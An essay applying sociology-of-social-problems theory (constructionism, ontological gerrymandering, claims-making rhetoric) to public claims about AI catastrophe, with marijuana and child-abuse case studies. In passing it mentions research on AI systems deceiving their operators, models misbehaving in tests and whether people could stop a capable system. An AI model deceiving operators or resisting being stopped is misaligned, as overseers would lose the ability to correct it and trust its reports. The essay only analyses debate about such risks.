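# Can sociologists study claims about AI catastrophe without judging whether they are true?

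## Claims about AI catastrophe and the sociology of social problems

The sociology of social problems deals with conditions that people regard as harmful and want changed. For about fifty years, many of its practitioners have studied the campaigns around such conditions more than the conditions themselves. They ask who raised the alarm, what evidence they offered, who took up the cause and what laws followed. *Making Sense of Social Problems* (Best and Harris 2013) collects case studies of teen suicide, phone use at the wheel, trans fats and the movement that blames vaccines for autism. Claims that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control (AI catastrophic risk, for short) are an obvious next subject. But they concern an event that has not happened, and well-informed people disagree about it. A sociologist might reasonably want to study the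 claims without judging whether they are true, but it is less clear that this is possible.

Suppose a sociologist concludes that alarm about AI catastrophe "was constructed" by a network of donors, online forums and laboratories. An opponent of AI regulation quotes this conclusion as proof that the fear is fake, and an AI safety researcher reads it as an attack. Both take it as a debunking, an argument that a belief deserves less credence because of how people came to hold it, but the sociologist may not have meant it that way.

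*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, used research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who maps the organisations that warn of AI doom. Weiss-Blatt had traced more than $1 billion in funding to a handful of donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good. Sacks argued that this money had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, though the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Matthew Adelstein, who writes in the movement's defence, offered a rival account of the distrust, replying that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern. He also said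 that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", a point that would hold even if Weiss-Blatt had traced all the funding correctly.

Part of the trouble is that the verb "construct" is ambiguous. *What Is Constructionism?* (Harris, 2010) distinguishes two things sociologists mean by it. They may mean that people have made a real thing, such as an institution or a career, or that people have given something a meaning it did not have to have. Our imaginary sociologist could be reporting that donors built organisations, which anyone can check against grant records, or that a group of people came to interpret advanced AI as a threat to the species when they might have interpreted it as a threat to wages. Neither finding implies that the threat is imaginary. But Harris also lists "fabricating" and "manufacturing" among sociologists' synonyms for constructing,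 and outside sociology those words are accusations. An article in Fast Company Middle East meant to debunk the story of AI annihilation, saying that it "did not emerge naturally; it was engineered". By contrast, Galanos's recorded talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, set out to examine how different social groups interpret the terms "AI" and "existential risk", though someone who saw only the two titles might not guess that the aims differed.

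### From harmful conditions to claims

For much of the twentieth century, sociologists saw social problems as harmful conditions that it was their job to identify and measure, a view called objectivism. Schneider, in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*, recounts how poorly objectivists defined their subject. C. Wright Mills complained in 1943 that textbook authors treated departures from their own Protestant, conservative, middle-class values as pathologies. Later sociologists wrote more neutrally of "dysfunction" and "disorganization", but still assumed that order and consensus were good.

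Textbooks usually define a social problem as a condition that harms large numbers of people. In the opening chapter of Best and Harris, Harris asks how many people make a large number, which harms count and who decides. AI catastrophe is even harder for an objectivist, who relies on this kind of definition, because nobody can count the victims of an extinction that has not occurred. The objectivist would first have to estimate its probability, and the parties disagree about that probability.

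Constructionism is the view that sociologists should study how people come to define conditions as problems. Its founding text in the sociology of social problems is *Constructing Social Problems* (1977), by Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse. In an interview, *What use is social problems theory?* (Caniglia and Recchi, 2018), Spector recalled that sociologists had been writing since the 1920s that social problems are what people think they are. None had built a consistent method on the idea, and they kept returning to the conditions themselves. Spector and Kitsuse resolved to avoid this, and declared on the book's first page that nobody had yet produced a real sociology of the subject.

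Spector and Kitsuse define a social problem as what people do when they make and respond to claims about some putative condition. The putative condition is the state of affairs the claim is about, and the word "putative" leaves open whether it exists. Claims-making is whatever people do to persuade others that a condition exists, is harmful and requires action. Spector and Kitsuse's long list of examples includes filing lawsuits, calling press conferences and organising boycotts. An open letter about AI or a hunger strike outside an AI laboratory would also qualify.

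The word "putative" is deliberately cautious. Prudence Rains, a former student of Kitsuse's, explained in 1975 that the phrase "reactions to mental illness" commits a writer to there being an illness, while "reactions that impute mental illness" does not. Similarly, "responses to the danger of AI" presupposes a danger, while "claims that AI is dangerous" leaves open whether there is one.

Under the programme's fairly strict rules, sociologists consider conditions only as claimants describe them. They ask whether a claim is viable, meaning whether people sustain it and win others over to it, and leave aside whether it is valid. Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, adds that Spector and Kitsuse wanted to know how claimants organise their activities rather than why they join in. Spector and Kitsuse demonstrated the approach with the American Psychiatric Association,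 whose members in the 1970s had to deal with charges that Soviet doctors were diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and locking them in hospitals. A sociologist could describe who brought the charges, what evidence they cited and how the association responded, without deciding whether the charges were correct.

Spector and Kitsuse ruled out the condition as a cause because they thought that a sociologist who admits it will start to see the claims as simple reactions to a threat and overlook the work of persuasion. The same concern applies to AI. A sociologist who is sure that AI is dangerous may explain the alarm of 2023 only by ChatGPT's abilities, although many other observers saw the same abilities and stayed calm. One who is sure that AI is harmless will look for a delusion or a scam.

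None of this denies that conditions exist. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, stresses that Spector and Kitsuse separated the study of organised crime from the study of organised crime as a social problem, and did not object to the former. Likewise, computer scientists can test whether AI systems deceive their operators while sociologists study the campaign to make people worry about such deception. Spector advised young researchers not to mix the two kinds of work.

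It proved hard to follow. In 1985 Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch accused constructionists of "ontological gerrymandering", meaning that they treated some claims as social products while accepting others as fact without argument. Constructionists have since divided, roughly, into a strict school that makes no assumptions about the alleged condition and a contextual school that uses evidence about conditions to explain and assess claims. Other sociologists thought constructionism was too detached. Schneider quotes Javier Treviño, who said that theories of social problems had "failed miserably" to provide a framework for meeting people's urgent needs. That complaint has some force if AI catastrophe is a real possibility, because people would then want other things from social science before a careful account of how campaigners talk.

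### Who makes claims about AI catastrophe, and who disputes them

A good example of such a claim is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They named a putative condition, conveyed how bad it was by listing it with pandemics and nuclear war, and called for action. They did not say how AI would kill everyone or how likely this was, which presumably made it easier for people with different views to sign. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that the warning soon appeared in a speech to the European Parliament, and that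 in 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI.

Alignment advocacy means organised efforts to persuade others that AI may act against human intentions with grave results, and that something must be done. Much of it took place out of public view, as advocates took jobs in laboratories, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this an "inside game". Philanthropists paid for a good deal of it. By 2023 Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on the risk, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). But *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

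The campaign groups are newer and more vocal. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to halt development of the most advanced systems. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in protest, and that they then founded Stop AI. Another group, ControlAI, pays popular video makers to cover the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one such collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own channel had drawn about 8,000 over 2025 and 2026.

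By 2026, the claims had reached the US Congress in a bill that would have seemed eccentric three years earlier. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that greatly surpasses human abilities and pause work on advanced systems ("Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", Reason, November 2026). Congress has not passed it.

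A counterclaim is a claim that the alleged problem is unreal, exaggerated, misdescribed or less urgent than another. Scholars of AI ethics often make the last kind, arguing that present, documented harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, deserve the attention now given to extinction. People in the industry are more likely to say that the danger is exaggerated and that regulation would do more damage. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement. A sociologist would therefore be mistaken to put "the laboratories" on one side of the dispute.

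Other counterclaimants explain the fear instead of rebutting it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes speakers who attribute the fear to science fiction, to male status anxiety and to an error resembling religious belief. Believers explain their opponents' views in a similar way. Six speakers in the catalogue blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety. These examples show what people argue, but they are too few to show how often. They still complicate the sociologist's position, because both camps already explain each other's beliefs by social and psychological causes, and one camp or the other will use whatever a sociologist publishes on those causes against its opponents.

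Claims about AI catastrophe have themselves become a putative condition. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had posted on the public forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack, as did Stop AI. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers, even when nobody calls for violence, and that those who spread it should answer for the results. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping campaigners for regulation together with violent extremists. Weiss-Blatt was also making claims, in which AI panic was the condition, violence was the harm and the "doomers" were responsible. Sociologists who analysed the doomers' rhetoric but treated Weiss-Blatt's account as background information would be taking a side.

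### Three senses of neutrality

"Neutral" can describe a study's claims, how its explanation works or what happens after publication, and a study may be neutral in one of these respects but not the others.

Neutrality of statement means that the study gives no verdict. A sociologist can write that the 2023 signatories claimed AI could cause extinction, without adding that they were right or wrong. This mostly takes discipline. Harris explains in Best and Harris that calling an assertion a claim implies neither belief nor disbelief, and that constructionists use the word for everyone's assertions, including those of government scientists. Readers may still take "claim" as a sneer, particularly if the writer uses it for campaigners but switches to "finding" for their critics.

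Neutrality of method means that the explanation does not depend on whether the claim is true. If a sociologist attributes the spread of the 2023 statement to its brevity and famous signatories, the explanation holds whether or not AI ever threatens anyone. A sociologist can easily lose this neutrality without noticing, for example by using the idea of a moral panic. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) applies this idea to AI, but the people it describes as sounding the alarm are largely the heads and investors of the laboratories, rather than the outside moralists of the classic model. That model, due to the sociologist Stanley Cohen, begins with a relatively minor incident that the media exaggerate. Calling a danger exaggerated requires some idea of its actual size. A writer could therefore use the model without ever saying that AI is safe, and still depend on the assumption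 that it is safer than people fear.

Neutrality of effect means that publication helps neither side. A study of AI alarm lacks it if, say, opponents of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act can quote it effectively in a hearing and the bill's supporters cannot. Authors have little control over this. Rains observed that a decision about what people are reacting to tends to become a statement about whether the reaction is warranted. Spector quoted the remark to Caniglia and Recchi and told researchers that if they did their work well, this would plague them too. Howard Becker, whose work on deviance shaped Spector and Kitsuse's, was less troubled. According to Schneider, Becker treated an accusation of bias as a complaint that the sociologist had told someone else's story, not necessarily that the story was inaccurate.

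The closest real counterpart to our imaginary study shows how the senses differ. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how a community of people worried about AI sustains itself through web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They aimed at "a rich analytical description", but also wrote that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" the community's claims, which invites readers to draw a conclusion about those claims from the description. Two years later, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cited the study as evidence that the field risks becoming an intellectual monoculture, and proposed rules to open the field's work to outside challenge. This use of the study was mild and constructive, whereas Sacks's use of Weiss-Blatt's map was neither mild nor constructive.

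Sociologists also affect the dispute when they decline to say whether warnings of AI catastrophe are sound. The people giving the warnings want something done, while many of their opponents would be content if nothing were, so the sociologists' silence hurts the first group more.

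## Ontological gerrymandering: doubting some claims while assuming others

Woolgar and Pawluch, writing in the journal *Social Problems*, accused Spector and Kitsuse and their followers of ontological gerrymandering. Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to suit one party, and ontology is the branch of philosophy that deals with what exists. The name implies that constructionists drew the boundary between doubtful claims and plain facts wherever it suited their argument.

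Woolgar came to the study of social problems from the sociology of science. In *The Value of Strident Agnosticism* (2022), he recalls arriving at McGill University in 1979 as a visitor and having to teach the course on social problems while Spector was on leave. Pawluch, then a graduate student, was the teaching assistant. At about the same time, Woolgar was criticising sociologists of science for a similar habit of explaining scientists' beliefs by social interests while taking the interests themselves as given.

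### How the argument works

The studies that Woolgar and Pawluch criticised follow a pattern:

1. The sociologist picks out a condition, such as marijuana smoking.
2. The sociologist shows that people's definitions of it changed over time.
3. The sociologist states that the condition itself stayed the same.
4. The sociologist concludes that the definitions changed for social reasons, and looks for these among interest groups, professions and political movements.

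The argument depends mostly on step 3, which we can call the constancy premise. If marijuana had changed as much as opinions about it, the opinions might have changed because the drug did. By assuming that the drug stayed the same, the sociologist can attribute the change in opinions to something else.

But the constancy premise is a claim about a condition, and constructionists are supposed to study such claims rather than make them. They ask who the official announcing that marijuana has become more dangerous is, what evidence he cites and whom he persuades, but nobody asks the same about their own claim that marijuana has not changed. Woolgar and Pawluch called this "selective relativism". Turska and Ludwig (2023), in *Back by popular demand, ontology*, quote their definition, "the differential susceptibility of phenomena to ontological uncertainty", which means roughly that the analyst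 treats some things as doubtful and not others. Turska and Ludwig add that analysts tend to assume that the same social group is responding before and after. "The public" of 1935 and "the public" of 1975, for example, contained many different people.

Woolgar and Pawluch complained that constructionists stated the constancy premise without argument, and that they broke their own rules by stating it at all. Neither complaint required showing that the premise was false. Even a sociologist with excellent evidence that marijuana stayed the same would break those rules by saying so.

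Weinberg (2018), in *La costruzione sociale e la teoria dei problemi sociali*, describes this technique as the predominant model for constructionist studies in the 1970s and gives the example of Peter Conrad's 1975 study of hyperactivity. Conrad wrote that before doctors discovered hyperactivity, adults saw this kind of behaviour as disruptive or disobedient and usually dealt with it at home or at school. He then asked how it had become a medical matter. The constancy premise is already present in step 1, because Conrad assumes that the doctors and the earlier parents and teachers were looking at the same behaviour.

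In a variant, the analyst says the condition did change, but not in the way people claimed. Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker*, gives the example of road accidents, where an analyst might report a fall while people see a growing problem. Weinberg describes how Craig Reinarman and Harry Levine compared what American politicians and journalists said about crack cocaine with official statistics, which indicated a much smaller problem. They attributed the alarm mainly to political interests and the media's taste for spectacle. Weinberg considers this kind of demonstration powerful, and it is hard to disagree. But it works only if the official statistics measure the problem fairly, and government agencies make claims too. Another constructionist could have studied how the agencies came to count crack users as they did.

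### Marijuana

Spector and Kitsuse used marijuana as an example in their 1977 book, arguing that claims and policies about the drug had changed while the drug had not. In *From Killer Weed to Drop-out Drug*, Himmelstein (1983) traced one large change in how the drug was defined. In the mid-1960s, people in the United States came to associate marijuana with passivity and lost ambition rather than violence. He explained this by changes in the organisations active in drug control, in the kinds of people thought to smoke marijuana and in what the drug symbolised.

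Later critics objected that marijuana had changed. Puddephatt points out that growers took up hydroponics and tried to raise the content of THC, the main intoxicant, which may have given health authorities more reason to worry. Woolgar concedes in a footnote that such claims weaken the example somewhat.

The objection has less force against Spector and Kitsuse than against people who kept repeating the example later. The stronger marijuana that Woolgar mentions dates from after the 1970s, so it could not have caused a shift in the mid-1960s or anything else that Spector and Kitsuse described in 1977. A later post on The Society Pages, a sociology website, uses marijuana to show that definitions of deviance grow out of shared perceptions. The post says that the drug "has changed relatively little in the last forty years", while conceding in the same sentence "some notable genetic and cultivation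 advances".

Even so, the post's conclusion may be right. The post was about Americans becoming more favourable to legalisation, and a stronger drug would presumably have made them less so. The sociologist therefore doesn't have to assume that marijuana stayed the same, only that it didn't change in a way that would explain the new opinions. This premise is easier to defend, but it involves more claims about the drug, because the sociologist must now know how it changed and what effect this should have had on opinion.

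Anyone who says a condition stayed the same has already decided which of its properties count. Puddephatt suggests that the French sociologist Bruno Latour would have said marijuana changed even if its chemistry did not, because it became part of rebellious music, political movements and medical research.

### Child abuse

Stephen Pfohl's 1977 study of the "discovery" of child abuse has the same structure. As Puddephatt summarises it, Pfohl argued that the beating of children had not changed over a long period, but that doctors began to define it as a clinical problem only in the 1950s. He explained the delay by saying that ordinary physicians were too close to parents to get involved. Paediatric radiologists, who interpret children's X-rays, did not have these ties, he argued, and their profession stood to gain from drawing attention to the injuries.

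The chronology gives this some support. Braunold (2023), in *Why 1962 Matters in the History of Clinicians' Responses*, recounts that the French forensic physician Ambroise Tardieu described the mistreatment of children in 1857 and explained how doctors could diagnose it, but that the medical establishment ignored him. In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey wrote about infants who had both bleeding around the brain and several broken bones. In 1955 Paul Woolley and William Evans considered whether some injuries could only result from repeated abuse. C. Henry Kempe and colleagues published "The Battered-Child Syndrome" in 1962, and by 1967 every American state had a law on reporting suspected abuse.

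Kempe said that he had talked about "non-accidental" injury for ten years beforehand and that few people had paid attention. The historian Jennifer Crane quotes him calling the new name a "jazzy title, designed to get physicians' attention". Since he described the same injuries under both names and only the second got a response, the name is a good candidate for a cause, but it is not the only one. Doctors published at least ten reports of inflicted injuries between 1956 and 1962, so Kempe's readers had more evidence than his listeners had in 1952.

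Pfohl could not easily have known that the beating of children had stayed constant. Before the 1960s, American doctors had no accepted diagnosis for it and no legal duty to report it, so there was little to count. Braunold notes that by 1980 the number of reported cases exceeded one million. We can't tell from that figure whether adults were hitting children more often or other people were reporting it more often. Good statistics on child abuse exist largely because the campaign succeeded, so they are missing for the years when Pfohl most needed them.

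Puddephatt's own objection is that Pfohl overlooked the role of X-rays, which, together with psychiatrists' case studies, revealed the lasting effects of beating for the first time. He draws on Latour's actor-network theory, which counts instruments and other objects among the things that shape knowledge. On this view, "child abuse" was more than a new label for an old practice, because it referred to harm that doctors had not previously been able to see.

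Crane's history supports part of this. X-rays showed fractures that were already healing, in one British case in seven ribs of a two-month-old baby, when any outward sign might have gone. But Crane also finds that the early researchers did little analysis of the long-term effects of abuse. The X-rays mostly provided evidence of old and repeated injuries, so Puddephatt seems to be wrong about which harm they revealed. X-rays had also existed since 1895, half a century before Caffey's article, and Tardieu had documented child abuse without them. X-rays alone therefore explain the timing no better than the ambitions of radiologists do.

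Still, the X-rays show a gap in the reasoning that is separate from the inconsistency Woolgar and Pawluch complained of. Even if a condition stays the same, people may change how they define it because the evidence about it has improved. So even if the constancy premise is true and properly argued for, it doesn't follow that interests or professional rivalries explain the change.

Few readers would take Pfohl to mean that child abuse is imaginary. If adults had always beaten children, the earlier silence seems mistaken, whereas if marijuana was always the same mild drug, the alarm does. The constancy premise is only that the condition did not change, so readers draw on other beliefs to decide whether it had been bad all along.

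### Can anyone avoid it?

Puddephatt distinguishes three aims in Woolgar and Pawluch's 1985 article. They wanted to describe how constructionists put together convincing explanations, an exercise they called an "ethnography of argument", and to expose an inconsistency in those explanations. They also raised the possibility that anyone who tries to explain anything about society has to manage the same inconsistency.

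Most respondents concentrated on the inconsistency. Weinberg reports that Ibarra and Kitsuse revised the constructionist programme to remove it, while Schneider replied that the best researchers were not guilty of it. Joseph Gusfield and Joel Best denied that it violated the principles of sound sociology, and Best argued that research has to rely on some objective conditions. Recchi (2018), in *Dalla sociologia dei problemi sociali ad alcuni problemi (sociali e non)*, defends Spector and Kitsuse differently, saying that their formulation is not an incorrect move when read within the form of social life in which people use such language. This seems a good defence of naming a condition, since a sociologist has to use some name for marijuana, but it is a weaker defence of asserting that marijuana stayed the same for thirty years.

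Woolgar and Pawluch asked, "What would an argument free from ontological gerrymandering look like?" In 2022 Woolgar answered, in effect, that there is no such argument. He calls gerrymandering "an unavoidable and omnipresent feature of sociological analysis", because sociologists always apply their scepticism selectively. To doubt what an official said about marijuana, for instance, they must assume that the official existed and said it. Woolgar adds that the critique was never meant simply to chastise other sociologists for an error, since that would have implied that there was a better way. Braun and Randell (2025), in *The politics of methodological reality practices of everyday life*, find the same practice throughout ordinary life, and they too think the problem cannot be solved.

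Woolgar recommends "strident agnosticism", a phrase he uses for Pawluch's way of working. The agnostic refuses to settle for any of the available definitions of a problem and keeps asking what others are possible. Woolgar insists that this is a sensibility and not a method, so a sociologist can't follow a procedure that guarantees agnosticism. He also denies that it is a way to claim neutrality and avoid political trouble, and says that refusing to accept any side's definition takes courage.

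If every study involves gerrymandering, the charge can't separate good studies from bad ones, so it is little help in designing one. However, the original complaint was that analysts chose which claims to doubt without arguing for the choice. Analysts have to choose, but they can also give their reasons. A sociologist could write that marijuana's potency was roughly constant from 1930 to 1965, give the evidence and say how the explanation would change if this were wrong. By Woolgar's standard that is still gerrymandering, but readers can check the assumption. Puddephatt similarly thinks sociologists should accept that they are claims-makers themselves, with the responsibilities this brings.

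Doubting every claim equally would not guarantee neutrality either. Bammer and Martin's *Repetition Strain Injury in Australia* (1992) examines a dispute over whether the arm and neck pain that many Australian workers reported was a physical injury caused by their jobs. It argues that treating all the medical claims as social products does most damage to the side with more scientific authority. The sociologist Evan Willis clearly sympathised with the workers, yet people who denied that the injury was physical cited his work. It is harder to predict which side would lose in the dispute about AI catastrophe, because both include eminent scientists.

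### Two sentences about 2023

Suppose a sociologist wants to explain why warnings about AI became much more prominent around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement. The sociologist is choosing between "Alarm surged in 2023 although the technology posed no new danger" and "Alarm surged because the systems became dangerous."

The second half of the "although" sentence is the constancy premise. To support it, the writer would have to know how dangerous AI was in 2022 and in 2023, and to have found no increase. But how dangerous AI was is much of what the signatories and their critics were arguing about. By assuming the premise, the writer can go straight to donors, open letters and journalists without showing that people were not responding to the systems themselves.

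With the "because" sentence, the sociologist assumes the opposite, that the danger increased, and also that people grew alarmed because they noticed the increase. The sociologist is now using the campaigners' account of AI as the explanation, and has to explain why some people stayed calm rather than, as with the "although" sentence, why others became alarmed.

Both sentences depend on an estimate of the same quantity, and neither includes evidence for it. Many academic readers would probably still find the "because" sentence more partisan, since it reads like a campaign leaflet, while the "although" sentence has the detached tone of social science.

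"No new danger" also doesn't mean "no danger". Someone who had been warning about AI for twenty years could accept the "although" sentence and mean that the public had finally noticed an old threat, as doctors finally noticed child abuse. An opponent of regulation could use it to mean that the public had panicked about nothing. If a sociologist publishes the sentence without saying which meaning is intended, readers will probably choose one themselves.

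Both sentences also assume that alarm surged. This too is a factual claim, which needs support from polls, counts of newspaper articles or lists of signatures, and a determined agnostic could question that evidence as well. Without some such fact there would be nothing to explain, which illustrates why Woolgar thinks gerrymandering is everywhere. But people on both sides of the argument about AI could accept that alarm surged, so assuming it is much less contentious than assuming that the danger did or did not increase.

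It is also a poor default to assume that AI systems' abilities stay constant. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). These scores are not evidence about 2023, but they show that a sociologist who wrote in spring 2026 that AI systems' abilities were not changing could have been badly wrong by autumn, possibly while the article was still under review.

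The scores show that the technology changed, but they don't prove that it posed a new danger, just as stronger marijuana need not do more harm if people smoke less of it. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system solves a certain kind of problem. Whether a system could cause a catastrophe also depends on what it tries to do, what its operators let it control, who else can use it and whether people could stop it in time. A sceptic can accept the 100% score and conclude that OpenAI has built a better tool, while an advocate of stricter controls can reply that a system that reasons better would be harder to stop.

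The change in ability is also less simple than a rise from 1% to 100%. The same model produced both November scores, which differed by nearly 30 points, so the results depend partly on the testing method. Some of an apparent increase in what AI systems can do, or in how often they misbehave, may come from better detection, just as doctors found more broken ribs once they began to X-ray infants. Someone who became alarmed after such a discovery would be responding to new evidence about an old system, and neither of the two sentences about 2023 covers that case.

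## Strict constructionism: studying the language of claims alone

A strict constructionist would write neither of the two sentences about 2023, because each depends on an estimate of how dangerous AI was. Strict constructionists respond to Woolgar and Pawluch by making no statements about the condition themselves and treating what everyone says about it, including scientists and sceptics, as putative. If a testing organisation reports that AI models' scores have soared, the analyst records the report and asks who repeated the figure and what they used it to argue. If a critic replies that the test measures nothing important, the analyst treats the reply the same way.

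### Ibarra and Kitsuse's scheme

In 1993 Kitsuse and his former student Peter Ibarra proposed, in *Vernacular Constituents of Moral Discourse*, to replace the term "putative condition", which they thought had caused confusion, with "condition-category". A putative condition is still a condition, so readers keep wondering whether it exists. A condition-category is a term that people use to classify what troubles them, which gives strict researchers something definite to look for. "Extinction risk from AI" is one, and so is "AI panic". People clearly use these terms, and the analyst can study how they use them without asking whether the risk or the panic is real.

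Ibarra and Kitsuse wanted sociologists to study "vernacular resources", the forms of everyday language available to anyone who wants to argue that something is wrong. People who warn of a real flood and people who warn of an imaginary one can use the same forms. Among these are five rhetorical idioms, each of which gives a condition-category a different moral meaning:

- **Loss:** something precious is disappearing and needs protectors. People say this about human skills that AI might make obsolete.
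- **Entitlement:** someone is denying people fair treatment, access or freedom. Complaints about biased hiring software usually take this form.
- **Endangerment:** something threatens people's health or safety.
- **Unreason:** someone is manipulating people or exploiting their ignorance, as when parents say that a chatbot preys on children.
- **Calamity:** an almost unimaginable disaster is coming. Speakers often present it as the source of many other problems, which helps to unite people who started with different worries.

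Counterrhetorics are the arguments people use to resist a claim. People using sympathetic counterrhetorics accept at least part of the problem but oppose the remedy, while those using unsympathetic ones reject both. Hudson (2015) reproduces definitions of all nine counterrhetorics in *Counter-rhetorics and sympathetic strategies…*, taken from a doctoral thesis about hurricane services for people with special needs in Florida. The AI examples here are invented.

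| Counterrhetoric | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Sympathetic* | | |
| Naturalizing | Calls the problem inevitable | "Somebody will build it anyway." |
| Costs involved | Says the remedy costs too much | "A pause would delay new medicines." |
| Declaring impotence | Agrees, but lacks the means to act | "We can't inspect every data centre." |
| Perspectivizing | Treats the claim as the claimant's opinion | "That's how it looks to you." |
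| Tactical criticism | Objects to the claimant's methods | "Hunger strikes put people off." |
| *Unsympathetic* | | |
| Antipatterning | Sees isolated incidents, not a pattern | "One model misbehaved in one test." |
| Telling anecdote | Uses one case to refute a generalisation | "They said that about the last model, and nothing happened." |
| Insincerity | Alleges a hidden motive | "The big laboratories want to shut out competitors." |
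| Hysteria | Calls the claimant irrational or emotional | "They've watched too many films." |

The remaining elements are motifs, styles and settings. Motifs are stock expressions such as "crisis", "epidemic" and "ticking time bomb". A claims-making style is how someone presents a claim, and it can be scientific, comic, theatrical, civic, legalistic or subcultural. A technical paper on deceptive AI is scientific in style, a hunger strike is theatrical, and an in-joke on an AI safety forum is subcultural. The setting, such as a newspaper, a court or a university, affects who may speak, for how long and in what terms. For example, a senator can cut off a witness at a hearing but not the author of a blog post.

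### The extinction statement and two replies

In the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the condition-category is "the risk of extinction from AI". The signatories presuppose that this risk exists rather than asserting it, because they begin with the word "Mitigating", which also implies that people can reduce the risk. They use the idioms of endangerment and calamity, but they don't trace other problems back to AI. The style is civic and rather dry. They blame nobody and ask nobody in particular to act.

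In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues quote the statement and reply to it at length. They are four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google. They concede that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility". Their main objection is that making extinction a global priority would draw effort away from addressing surveillance, biased decisions and other present harms, because governments pass only so many laws a year and academics have limited time. They also worry that using "such an emotive issue" to draw attention to AI safety may backfire.

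Other passages are less sympathetic. Richards and colleagues use the counterrhetoric of hysteria when they mention a "frenzy of concern" and "pseudo-religious fervor". They also use a telling anecdote to counter the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They cite the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

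Some of their article is harder to classify. They suggest that people who think of evolution as a contest between species may be influenced by "patriarchal assumptions". Treating an idea as one group's point of view is perspectivizing, which the scheme counts as sympathetic, but they also say that the idea misrepresents evolution. Later they compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They add that most AI researchers must not really accept such reasoning, since those researchers still work on AI. One analyst might code this passage as costs, a second as hysteria and a third as insincerity. A published study would need to have several people code the texts separately and to report how often they agreed.

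James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is blunter. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls the claims "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the reaction "hysteria". He also alleges insincerity, saying that companies and commentators use people's taste for apocalypse to gain attention. He lists earlier warnings that he thinks proved wrong, including those about famine and overpopulation. He writes that the question is not whether those who warn about AI are right, "since they are not", but why they say it. A strict constructionist treats that question as part of the material to be studied, like everything else Lewis wrote, though a less strict sociologist might adopt it as a research topic.

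All three texts use nuclear war as the standard for a real catastrophe, but they disagree about what else belongs beside it. The signatories add pandemics and AI. Richards and colleagues include pandemics and climate change but not AI. Lewis thinks nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, and he cites a 2019 warning about the next pandemic as an example of exaggeration. He also blames films about nuclear war, including *Dr. Strangelove*, for teaching people to expect technological doom. Richards and colleagues mention the same film to make almost the opposite point, that a very simple machine could kill enormous numbers of people.

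None of these writers could reasonably dispute that description. It is also useful in practice, because it shows that proving AI could cause extinction would answer Lewis but not Richards and colleagues, who already grant the possibility and object to making it a priority. An attentive reader could have noticed this without the scheme, but the scheme makes the analyst look for the same things in both texts they like and texts they dislike.

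The three texts differ greatly in length, though. A one-sentence statement that also has to attract hundreds of signatures has little room for an accusation of hysteria, so the absence of one there doesn't show that advocates are more polite. To compare how politely the two camps write, the analyst would need texts of similar length and type.

The scheme is also tilted, because it assigns idioms to people who raise a problem and counterrhetorics to people who resist. Who is resisting depends on the condition-category the analyst starts from. Lewis warns that AI rules, if they become law, will stifle economies and hurt the less well-off more than elites. If the analyst starts from "overregulation", Lewis is raising the problem, and an advocate of the rules who replies that industry always says this is using the counterrhetoric of insincerity. An even-handed analyst would therefore have to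 do the analysis twice, starting from each side's condition-category in turn.

### What the analyst still has to assume

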